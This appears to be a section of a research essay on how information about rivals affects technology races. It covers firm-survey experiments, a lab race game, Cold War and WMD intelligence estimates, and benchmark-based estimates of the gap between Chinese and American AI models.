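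The experiment by Baumann and colleagues is the best experimental support for the idea that one piece of information corrects both underestimates and overestimates, but its evidence on overestimates is thin. They fitted a single straight line through all the firms, and only a small minority had overestimated their rivals. Firms also had little room to cut AI spending, because most planned to spend no more than a tenth of their investment on it.

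Some firms that seemed to overestimate their rivals may also have been right. Baumann and colleagues calculated a separate figure for each combination of country, sector and size class, using answers from an average of 56 firms per group and only three in the smallest. With 56 firms and a true share of 28 per cent, the figure would often be wrong by six points or more. If it was too low, a firm with an accurate estimate would seem to have overestimated its rivals, and accepting the "correction" would make its estimate worse.

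Because most errors were underestimates, accurate information on average made firms plan to adopt more technology. Both teams welcome this and suggest that governments could use information campaigns as a cheap way to speed up adoption. If AI developers also tend to underestimate each other, the same kind of campaign would speed up the AI race.

### Rivals at home and abroad

In the twelve-country experiment, firms in every country believed that companies in Germany, France and Italy invested in AI more often than companies at home. In fact, six of the twelve countries had higher rates than the average of those three, and one was about level. Baumann and colleagues call this a "reputation mirage", because firms seemed to judge the larger economies by their reputation. Actual rates ran from 20 per cent in Greece to 48 per cent in Austria, but firms' average guesses for their own country fell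 between about 12 and 22 per cent.

Correct figures did little to change firms' mistaken view of the gap between the three largest economies and their own country. Firms in the control group expected those economies to lead by 4.6 points over the following year, and firms that had received the figures still expected a lead of 3.6. The information had raised their estimates for both the largest economies and their own country. An observer can therefore estimate each competitor's activity more accurately and still be wrong about the gap between them, which is what matters in a race.

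Each extra point of expected AI investment among domestic rivals raised AI's share of a firm's own planned investment by 0.57 points, while expecting more AI investment from foreign rivals had no clear effect. Baumann and colleagues suggest that firms may see domestic companies as their real competitors, or may think that a company in similar conditions is a better guide to whether AI would be worth the money.

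If fear of falling behind explains the response, it should be stronger where competition is fiercer. Baumann and colleagues found an effect of 0.80 in markets with many competing firms and 0.42 in markets dominated by a few, although they warn that the larger estimate is unreliable. The Italian experiment found the opposite pattern for robots, with estimates of 0.57 and 0.73, but chance could explain the difference. So some of the firms may have been learning from their rivals that robots are useful instead of racing them, and firms that adopt robots for that reason have no particular reason to neglect safety.

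### From adoption to capability

Both experiments concern how many firms use a technology, which is easier to measure than how capable a rival's AI systems are. A company knows whether it uses robots, so a central bank can ask companies and count the answers, but no institution can produce a comparable figure for the capability gap between two AI developers. The experiments also gave firms an average for many anonymous competitors, none of which would win a decisive prize by adopting first. A government may instead be worried about one named rival that might win such a prize.

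A developer gains by exaggerating its own test scores, whereas a central bank gains nothing by exaggerating how many firms use AI. If firms gave a central bank's figure a weight of only about a third, they might reasonably give a competitor's claims about itself less.

Finally, both experiments recorded what firms planned to do. Some firms may not follow through, and others may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Cullen and colleagues doubt that firms were trying to please them, because this would presumably have raised the answers about AI as well as those about robots. They hope to use customs and tax records to check whether the firms bought more robots.

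### When a correction is unwelcome

People may resist information that contradicts something they care about. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported experiments in which participants read mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, and some also read a correction. In one case, conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had. This became known as the backfire effect. If it were common, disclosure could strengthen the beliefs it was meant to correct.

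Later research suggests that corrections rarely backfire. In 2019 Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported five experiments with more than 10,100 participants, covering 52 issues on which they thought corrections might backfire, and found that none did. In the experiments on firms, beliefs also moved towards the published figures, but few managers have a political attachment to their guess about how many competitors use robots. Officials who have argued for years that a rival is ahead or behind might defend that view more strongly.

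Disclosure could have entrenched mistaken estimates even though it did not backfire. Both surveys of firms recorded only a best guess, not how sure the firm was. The Italian firms' estimates stayed well below the truth even after they received the figure. If managers then felt more certain because their new estimate drew on a central bank's data, the experiment partly corrected their estimates but also entrenched the remaining error.

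### When the rival decides what to reveal

In these experiments researchers chose what to reveal, but rivals usually decide for themselves what to disclose. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory of unravelling in a laboratory game published in 2021. One player saw a secret number and could show it or say nothing, but could not lie. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate.

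According to the theory, everyone except holders of the lowest number should reveal their number. In the experiment, players revealed high numbers and often hid lower ones. The guessers did not allow for this enough, so they guessed too high when the other player said nothing. The players who kept quiet had predicted this fairly accurately, so they had a reason to stay silent.

The same mistake would make observers overestimate a silent AI developer that wanted to look strong, and underestimate one that wanted to look weak. Jin, Luca and Martin found that the mistake persisted when players did not get repeated feedback about the hidden numbers. Intelligence agencies usually lack such feedback, because they may wait decades to learn what a rival was hiding, if they ever do.

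### A race in which each side can see the other

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) let participants take a risk to get ahead, which none of the experiments described so far allowed. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more that round.

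The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

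The table gives average earnings in points for a race of nine rounds, the expected length, calculated from the rules of the game.

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe, each player | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe, each player | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One unsafe choice by one player, that player | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| One unsafe choice by one player, the other player | 9 | 9 | 9 |

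A player who chooses unsafe development once, against a rival who never does, wins by half a step and takes the whole prize, so the game is like a fully decisive race in the models. At the two higher levels of risk, both players would do far better if they always chose safe development, but each is tempted to choose unsafe development and has reason to fear that the other will.

The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. On average, players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, or that a player's general willingness to gamble would help explain their choices.

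They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to match their rival. Among players who had chosen safe development in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high when the rival had just made one. But some pairs may have been bolder than others, which would make the two players' choices similar even if neither was reacting to the other. In a second analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and was no longer quite statistically significant.

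The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han included race position in four versions of their main analysis, and its effect was statistically significant in only one. That effect applied to rounds after both players had chosen safely, when each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. In the same analysis, however, players who had just made an unsafe choice were somewhat more likely to make another if they were further ahead.

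The result is mixed partly because position depends on past choices. Players who like taking risks get ahead by taking them, so many leaders are habitual risk-takers, which could hide a real tendency for people to take more risks when they fall behind. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

The rules also give players who have fallen behind a reason to be unsafe that real developers may not have. Only a winner or a player who ties can suffer a setback, so someone who expects to lose can choose unsafe development and collect the higher payment each round without risking one. The model of Armstrong and colleagues has a similar feature, but a real AI developer that is trailing could cause an accident with the system it already has.

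### Telling a laggard the truth

Players in this game always saw both sides' progress, past choices and accumulated risk. The experiment therefore shows how informed players behave in different positions, but not what happens when an uninformed player learns the truth. Researchers could test that by hiding the rival's progress from a random half of the pairs.

If the one significant estimate is right, its implications are similar to those of the race models. A player who has a 50 per cent chance of making an unsafe choice when the race is level and both players have just been careful would have about a 57 per cent chance when a full step behind. Correcting a player's mistaken belief that the race is level would therefore raise the chance from 50 to about 57 per cent, and correcting a mistaken belief that they are a step behind would lower it by the same amount.

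The experiments on firms had similar effects on plans. Firms that learned they had underestimated their rivals planned to spend more or adopt more, and those that had overestimated domestic rivals planned to spend less. Nobody measured whether either group became more careless. A lagging firm with money can catch up by investing, whereas players in the race game could go faster only through unsafe development.

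People playing for a few pounds may also behave differently from officials or executives. Wargames come closer to the circumstances officials and executives face. In 2025 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported that races tended to be destabilising across 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. They relied on facilitators' observations and did not compare players who had different information about their rivals.

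If players copy each other's choices, telling a laggard how careful its rival has been may matter more than telling it how far ahead the rival is. A company that learns that the leader is testing its systems thoroughly has less reason to skip its own tests, even if it also learns that it is further behind than it thought. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could report on precautions as well as capabilities. But these reports could do harm if they showed that the leader was neglecting precautions, because in the game an unsafe choice by one player made an unsafe reply more likely.

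## Military rivalries in which estimates were later checked

A government that misjudges a rival has far more at stake than a player in an experiment. In a few military rivalries, historians have since learned what the rival actually had from its archives, from spies and satellites, or from inspectors who arrived later. They can check the government's old estimates, which nobody can yet do for AI, and see what it did once it had better information.

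### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In a panel discussion transcribed as the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali says that officers from NATO countries counted the bombers overhead at a 1955 Soviet air show without realising that the same aircraft kept circling back. On the same panel, the journalist Fred Kaplan says that American analysts also measured the floor space of Soviet aircraft factories, and came to expect about 500 Soviet long-range bombers by 1961. The CIA's economists then showed that the factories could not be building nearly that many, and photographs from the U-2, a high-flying spy plane, confirmed this. In 1961 the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, counted about 150 Soviet heavy bombers, including tankers, when the United States had 555 B-52s.

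Kaplan says that many analysts were convinced the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack, so they then decided that it must be building missiles instead of bombers. The forecast of 500 stayed the same. The evidence had corrected their estimate of the bombers but had not changed their belief about Soviet aims, and that belief led to their next mistake.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed to have organised mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), reports that the agency's analysts accepted this claim as fact that June. Khrushchev was bluffing, and he may have known how well the bluff was working, because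 a Soviet spy on the staff of the American Joint Chiefs had access to the national intelligence estimates.

The table compares American estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers with the number the Soviet Union turned out to have. The agencies combined their views in a national estimate, but the Air Force dissented.

| Date | Agencies' forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Agencies' estimate, June 1961 | Agencies' estimate, September 1961 | Actual launchers |
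|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (for September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

The Air Force's forecast for 1961 was no higher than the other agencies' range, although people often blame it for the missile gap. It differed from the other agencies mainly in its forecasts for later years. Emery-Xu and colleagues repeat a claim that the Air Force estimated in 1957 that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. By February 1960, at least, the Air Force expected only 35 launchers that summer and hundreds no earlier than about 1961 or 1962.

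The agencies were wrong mainly because they saw the Soviet Union testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and assumed it would deploy many. The SS-6 worked well, but it was enormous and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, so Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. Analysts could count test flights but had to guess how many missiles Soviet leaders had privately decided to deploy.

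American intelligence agencies also disagreed about what it meant that nobody could find the Soviet missiles. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch areas and confirmed only one, the test range. The CIA's Roland Inlow reckoned that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, which would be hard to hide. The Air Force concluded that American intelligence was missing the evidence. Parts of the Soviet Union had never been photographed, so neither reading was absurd. Soviet forces then shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph some of the suspected sites, and the flights ended. Despite the earlier rounds of evidence, the agencies still disagreed in August 1960, when they offered three forecasts for mid-1963, of 200, 400 and 700 missiles, with 36 dissenting footnotes.

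Better sources settled the matter within about a year. American spy satellites first returned film in August 1960. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. His report would not have been enough on its own, but by summer the satellite pictures had improved enough to show launch sites under construction. The September 1961 estimate, published by the Office of the Historian as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. That was still too high, but its forecast for mid-1963 proved right. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50 launchers. Its estimates had also become much more accurate, though more slowly than the others'.

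### Why the build-up continued

The United States had 42 ICBMs in mid-1961, about ten times as many as the Soviet Union. Two days after the September estimate, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed many more. Its figures add up to 999 ICBMs by mid-1965, with another 480 missiles on submarines. By 1967, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs alone, according to McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967).

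The timing explains a little of this. General Curtis LeMay mentions in his *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS* (1961) that McNamara had circulated a draft for comment on 29 August, before the new estimate. The final version still credited the Soviet Union with 25 to 50 launchers. But the government had years to change course and did not, even though analysts reported in March 1963 that they saw no sign of a Soviet attempt to match American numbers (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, 1963).

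McNamara said he had to plan for missiles the Soviet Union might build later. He expected it to have 200 to 400 ICBMs in mid-1964, but he chose a force that would match the Soviet force even if the Air Force's forecast of about 850 came true. An accurate count of existing launchers does little to change such a plan. Still, the new satellites weakened his argument, as he partly admitted. He was confident that the United States would see any larger Soviet build-up in time to respond, and a new Minuteman took about 26 months from order to deployment, so he could have built fewer and waited to see whether more were needed.

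Much of the plan did not depend on Soviet missiles. McNamara's staff listed 1,200 to 1,700 targets for 1965, of which 800 were cities, airfields, air defences and other sites that were not missile launchers. Kennedy also wanted more than the ability to retaliate. In a December 1962 conversation, published in the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget* (1962), he said the second purpose of the build-up was to attack the Russians if they seemed about to attack, or to reduce the damage they could do.

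Politics also influenced the number of missiles. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that McNamara chose 1,000 Minutemen because Congress would find that number large enough, and could not have shown that it was necessary. Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011) quotes the passage, in which Bundy says that the Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. The correction may therefore have helped McNamara refuse the larger numbers, but nobody can say how many missiles the United States would have built if it had kept believing in the gap.

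The more accurate estimate also had dangers, because a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union was worth discussing only if the Soviets were weak. In July 1961, when the old estimate was already in doubt, military and intelligence leaders presented Kennedy with plans for such an attack, according to a memorandum of the meeting published in The American Prospect (1994). The magazine reports that some of them saw late 1963 as the best opportunity. The memorandum records planning, not a decision, and McNamara's plan that September rejected pursuing a force able to disarm the Soviet Union as almost certainly infeasible.

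In October 1961 Kennedy had the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, describe American nuclear strength in public. Kennedy feared that the Soviet Union and other countries might believe his own campaign speeches about American weakness, according to Reeves in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*. Gilpatric recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) that the speech made his talks with European allies easier. It also showed Khrushchev that his bluff had failed. A year later Khrushchev secretly put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and historians usually count Soviet weakness in ICBMs among the reasons. The speech was probably only one influence on him, but the sequence counts against the idea that accurate beliefs on both sides calm a rivalry.

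### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik I, the first artificial satellite. In this case Americans had underestimated their rival rather than overestimated it. President Eisenhower knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme, but Emery-Xu and colleagues say that his government thought it was less advanced than it was and gave the American programme, Vanguard, a low priority. The launch was very convincing evidence because anyone with a suitable radio could hear the satellite.

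Sputnik surprised intelligence analysts less than it surprised the public. Before the launch, *National Intelligence Estimate Number 11-5-57* (1957) had already described the Soviet missile programme as extensive and of very high priority. Eisenhower gave Vanguard more priority after Sputnik, but its first attempt to launch a satellite failed in December. An Army team put the first American satellite into orbit at the end of January 1958, so the true gap in satellites was about four months.

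Sputnik corrected an American underestimate of Soviet satellite capabilities, but it helped to produce an overestimate of Soviet missiles. Parkinson and Potter report that the ICBM test and the Sputnik launches led the agencies to write a new estimate that December, and they date the missile-gap controversy from it. The agencies thought that the Soviet ICBM programme might already be a crash programme, and within a few years they were forecasting hundreds of launchers.

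The satellite had shown that the Soviet Union could build a very powerful rocket, but not how many it would build. The rocket, the SS-6, was a much better space launcher than weapon, and it went on launching Soviet spacecraft for years after the military had lost interest in it. Observers of a striking AI demonstration can make the same mistake if they treat one success as a measure of everything the developer has in use.

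It is harder to say whether the American government spent too much on space. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that NASA received more than 4 per cent of the federal budget between 1964 and 1966. That was a lot of money for a race over a four-month gap, but prestige and science were also at stake, and no later discovery could show what they were worth.

### The German bomb

The physicists who pressed for an American atomic bomb had good reasons to fear Germany. German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin in 1938, and some of the world's best physicists had stayed in Germany. Nobody outside the country knew that its government had turned down a crash programme in 1942. That December, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. German scientists had still not managed one when the war in Europe ended, so they were well over two years behind.

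By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was doing no large-scale work on an atomic bomb, but American officials wanted firmer proof. They got it in November 1944 from the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies to find out what German scientists had done. In Strasbourg the mission captured the papers of a leading German physicist, which showed that the German project was small and still experimental.

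The American programme, the Manhattan Project, did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, resigned in late 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme, but almost no one else did. The project tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany's surrender. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and that some concern remained until the test, although calculations had shown this was very unlikely. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who argued that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany had clearly lost.

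By then the project had other purposes. The United States was still at war with Japan, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. The project also took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944, and its leaders had strong reasons to want a result. A correction in 1940 or 1941 might have had more effect, because fear of a German bomb was then the main argument for the work. But no spy could have provided one, since the German government had not yet made its decision. Einstein later said he would have done nothing had he known Germany would fail, but that failure was not yet settled when he acted.

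### Iraq's declaration

In November 2002 the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give a full account of its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq responded in December with about 12,000 pages and claimed to have no banned weapons. Two months earlier, American intelligence agencies had estimated that Iraq probably had at least 100 tons of chemical weapons agent and was making more. The United States and its allies dismissed the declaration and invaded in March 2003.

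After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of well over a thousand people, searched the country and questioned its officials. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991 and that there was no sign it had resumed production. The group found only old munitions from before 1991. Iraq's 2002 weapons declaration was incomplete but largely true about stockpiles.

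Few people believed Iraq's denial that it had banned weapons, partly because it would have denied having them in either case. Iraq needed evidence that only an innocent government could provide, but it had few records to offer because it had destroyed many of the weapons in secret. It had also lied before, admitting in 1995 to a biological weapons programme that it had denied for years. Saddam Hussein may also have wanted some doubt to remain, since he feared Iran more than he feared American inspectors.

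Inspectors who returned to Iraq in November 2002 provided better evidence. They carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no stockpiles. How much this should have changed an observer's mind depends on how likely the inspectors were to find weapons if Iraq had them. A hypothetical observer who was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons should drop to 47 per cent if the inspectors would have found them nine times in ten. If Iraq hid things so well that they would have succeeded only one time in ten, the observer should still be 89 per cent sure. This second case resembles that of the Air Force in 1960, which also took missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. In both disputes, the failure to find weapons was strong evidence against them only for someone who thought the search was a good one.

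Correcting an underestimate of Iraq's nuclear programme contributed to a later overestimate. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that the programme was much more advanced than Western agencies had thought. A presidential commission found in 2005 that this experience had shaped the mistaken assessment of Iraq in 2002, because analysts were determined not to underestimate the country again. Such overcorrection is easy to miss because it can take a decade to appear, and the rival has changed by then.

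### South Africa's hidden weapons

In January 2003 the White House contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had given up its nuclear weapons and proved it. South Africa assembled its first bomb in 1979 and had six by the end of the 1980s. It dismantled them around 1990, and President F. W. de Klerk disclosed them in 1993. International inspectors then examined sites and production records and accepted his account.

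Until 1993, outsiders suspected that South Africa had a nuclear weapons programme but did not know its size. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this ignorance prevented an arms race, because South Africa's rivals did not know how far behind they were, and that it kept the international response moderate. The United States had embargoed nuclear fuel when South Africa refused inspections.

In 1977, midway through South Africa's nuclear weapons programme, a Soviet satellite photographed what appeared to be a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and the Soviet Union told the United States. Several governments put pressure on South Africa, which closed the site. Since foreign governments reacted to this strong but partial evidence, they might have reacted more strongly to proof of six bombs.

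Disclosing South Africa's nuclear bombs earlier probably would not have started an arms race. Its neighbours were poor and had no nuclear industry, so they could not have built bombs in reply. South Africa's leaders also planned to reveal the bombs to Western governments if Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, in the hope of getting help. The quiet outcome depended on political change at home and the end of the Cold War. If the programme had continued, the discovery of a larger arsenal might have caused more alarm than an early announcement. The case shows that a state can hide a serious capability for more than a decade, so a rival's silence is not good evidence that it is weak.

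### The fourfold table

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four historical cases to illustrate their race model, in which public knowledge calms rivals who are far apart in capability and alarms those who are close. They sort the cases by whether information about capabilities was private or public, and by the size of the gap between the leader and the laggard. Each entry in the table is the level of risk the laggard takes.

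| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Low (South Africa's nuclear programme) | High (ICBM race) |
| Public information | High (Space Race) | Low (Non-Proliferation Treaty) |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that most of these countries stay out of the race because they can see they are so far behind the nuclear powers that racing would be futile, though a country with bitter enough enemies, such as North Korea, may race anyway. This is plausible, but the treaty also brings inspections, and breaking it can lead to sanctions or an attack. Those might keep countries out of the race even if every arsenal were secret.

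The ICBM race fits the model only if leader and laggard are defined by what people believed at the time. The United States was ahead in 1961 but acted as the laggard because it had misjudged its rival, a mistake the model doesn't allow for. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have raced if Soviet leaders had backed up their boasts, but those leaders had almost nothing to show. A more useful test came in September 1961, when the United States learned that it was far ahead. The table implies low risk in that situation, yet the build-up continued. The build-up was also a race to produce more of an existing weapon, while competitors in the model neglect safety to be first with a new one, a distinction the paper itself draws.

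The Space Race fits better. The gap was small, the Soviet success was public, and the United States hurried. However, the risk was a failed launch or the death of a crew, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it was probably lower than in many other technology races. They also treat the Space Race and the ICBM race as separate cases, although both were between the same two countries and began in earnest with the same Soviet rocket in the same few months.

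South Africa is the weakest case. Its capability was far below that of the superpowers and far above that of its neighbours, so it is hard to find a small gap between it and any rival. The low risk may owe more to the lack of a competitor.

The German bomb, which the paper discusses elsewhere, could go in either private cell. If American scientists believed they were roughly level with Germany, the gap was small, and the case contradicts the table's prediction of low risk. If they believed they were well behind, the gap was large and the case fits. A case that can so easily be classified either way cannot test the theory, and with one example in each cell, the table can only illustrate it. Iraq has no cell because the danger there was an attack on a weaker state rather than careless development.

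### Which cases become famous

All these cases except South Africa's are well known because somebody exposed a large error, so they are a poor sample of estimates in general. The September 1961 estimate, which sharply cut the ICBM figure, also contained a largely forgotten figure that no politician campaigned on. Analysts reported that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. This was essentially their estimate from June, and the new evidence had made them more confident in it.

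Some large underestimates are also little known. Wohlstetter (1974) recalls that influential early American studies assumed the country's defences would not have to deal with ICBMs before the late 1960s, which was wrong by several years. After the missile gap, American estimates of the Soviet force may have drifted too low. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara expected 600 to 700 Soviet launchers in the 1968 fiscal year, up from the 514 to 582 that the agencies had forecast in 1965. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. The low estimates might have been an overcorrection after the embarrassment of 1961, or the result of a Soviet decision that nobody could have predicted.

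Choosing cases for their large errors makes disclosure look more helpful than it is, since evidence is most likely to help when an estimate starts far off. Historians seldom write about a sound estimate that a misleading report made slightly worse.

This choice of cases also makes mistakes look more dangerous than they usually are, because an error that led to no arms race or war attracts little interest. Some errors also never come to light. If de Klerk had dismantled the six bombs and said nothing, histories might now say that outsiders suspected South Africa of building nuclear weapons but that it never did, and a wrong estimate would be recorded as correct.

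## How accurately outsiders can measure a rival's AI models

Outsiders often have better access to a rival's AI than analysts had to Soviet missiles in 1960, because they can run many of the rival's models themselves. But their results depend on which tasks they set and how hard they try to get good work out of the model. Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones in 2026 ranged from under two months to nine months, and some of the conflicting estimates concern the same model.

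### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. One benchmark gives a poor measure of a gap, because a model can be strong at mathematics and weak at programming. Testers therefore collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks and fit them to a single scale. A common way to do this is item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. In its simplest form, each model has a capability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the model solves the task with probability

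1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

A model solves a task half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. A computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. The models don't all need to take the same tests, as long as the sets of tests they take overlap enough.

The tester then looks for the date when the leader first reached the rival's score. The leader has seldom had a model with exactly that score, because models come out weeks or months apart. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01, lists three solutions. The tester can count from the leader's model just below the rival's score, from the one just above it, or from a trend line drawn through the leader's models.

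The estimated lag of a rival's model depends heavily on which model it is compared with. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model from April 2026, 151.6 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025) are American models with similar scores. Kimi K2.6 is more than eight months behind when compared with GPT-5, but five months behind when compared with Gemini 3 Pro.

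Epoch AI repeats the comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 rather than picking one model. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It tests significance by recalculating the index from many random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counts the open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it beats that leader in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. The average gap under this rule is four months. The average is six months if the best estimate of the open-weight model's index score must be higher than the older leader's.

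The 5 per cent rule resolves uncertainty in the laggard's favour, so poor data make the gap look smaller. If Epoch AI had fewer scores for a model, its estimate of the model's capability would be less certain, and the model would appear to catch up with more recent leaders by chance.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, made the best-documented official estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on 24 April 2026. A week later, CAISI (2026) reported that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

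CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers and tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields. It combined the results with older ones to fit a scale covering 16 benchmarks and 35 models, with each field weighted equally. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. The table compares V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day before V4 Pro, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

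| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No, though some third parties may have seen them | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
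| FrontierScience | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Three mathematics competitions | Yes | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |
| Capability on CAISI's scale | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above V4 Pro, which implies that its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI compared V4 Pro with older American models and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

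CAISI gives a 95 per cent margin of 28 points either way for V4 Pro's score. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, American models gained roughly 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, or about 33 a month. At that pace, the margin equals less than a month of progress. The choice of tests made a much larger difference. CAISI notes that DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

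### Objections to the eight months

CAISI created PortBench itself, and when the evaluation came out, CAISI had promised a full description of the test but had not published one. Without it, a sceptic in Beijing cannot tell whether the tasks are a fair sample of programming or happen to suit American models.

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, also has an interest in the result. It describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and the Trump administration directed CAISI in its AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models. It isn't obvious which result would suit such an agency best, because a large gap between American and Chinese models would make American industry look good, while a small one would help to justify spending and export controls.

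CAISI's main defense against this charge is that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. This commitment does not cover earlier choices, such as which fields to include. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning test in the results for V4 Pro, so it may have counted for as much as the three mathematics competitions together.

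A more serious objection to DeepSeek's smaller figure is that the company chose the tests and could have trained on the public ones. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the old answers. V4 Pro did badly on both tests whose tasks are not public, as one would expect if training on public tests had inflated its other scores. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, so it probably didn't get the low scores elsewhere by running the model incorrectly.

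Another possible explanation is that V4 Pro is weaker at hard tasks and did not train on the easy ones. It also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, and the mathematics tests, on which it matched the leaders, are too easy to separate the models. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model that CAISI puts 511 points below GPT-5.5, scored between 90 and 93 per cent on them. Either way, DeepSeek's figure of two months looks too small, because many of the tests behind it could not have revealed a larger gap.

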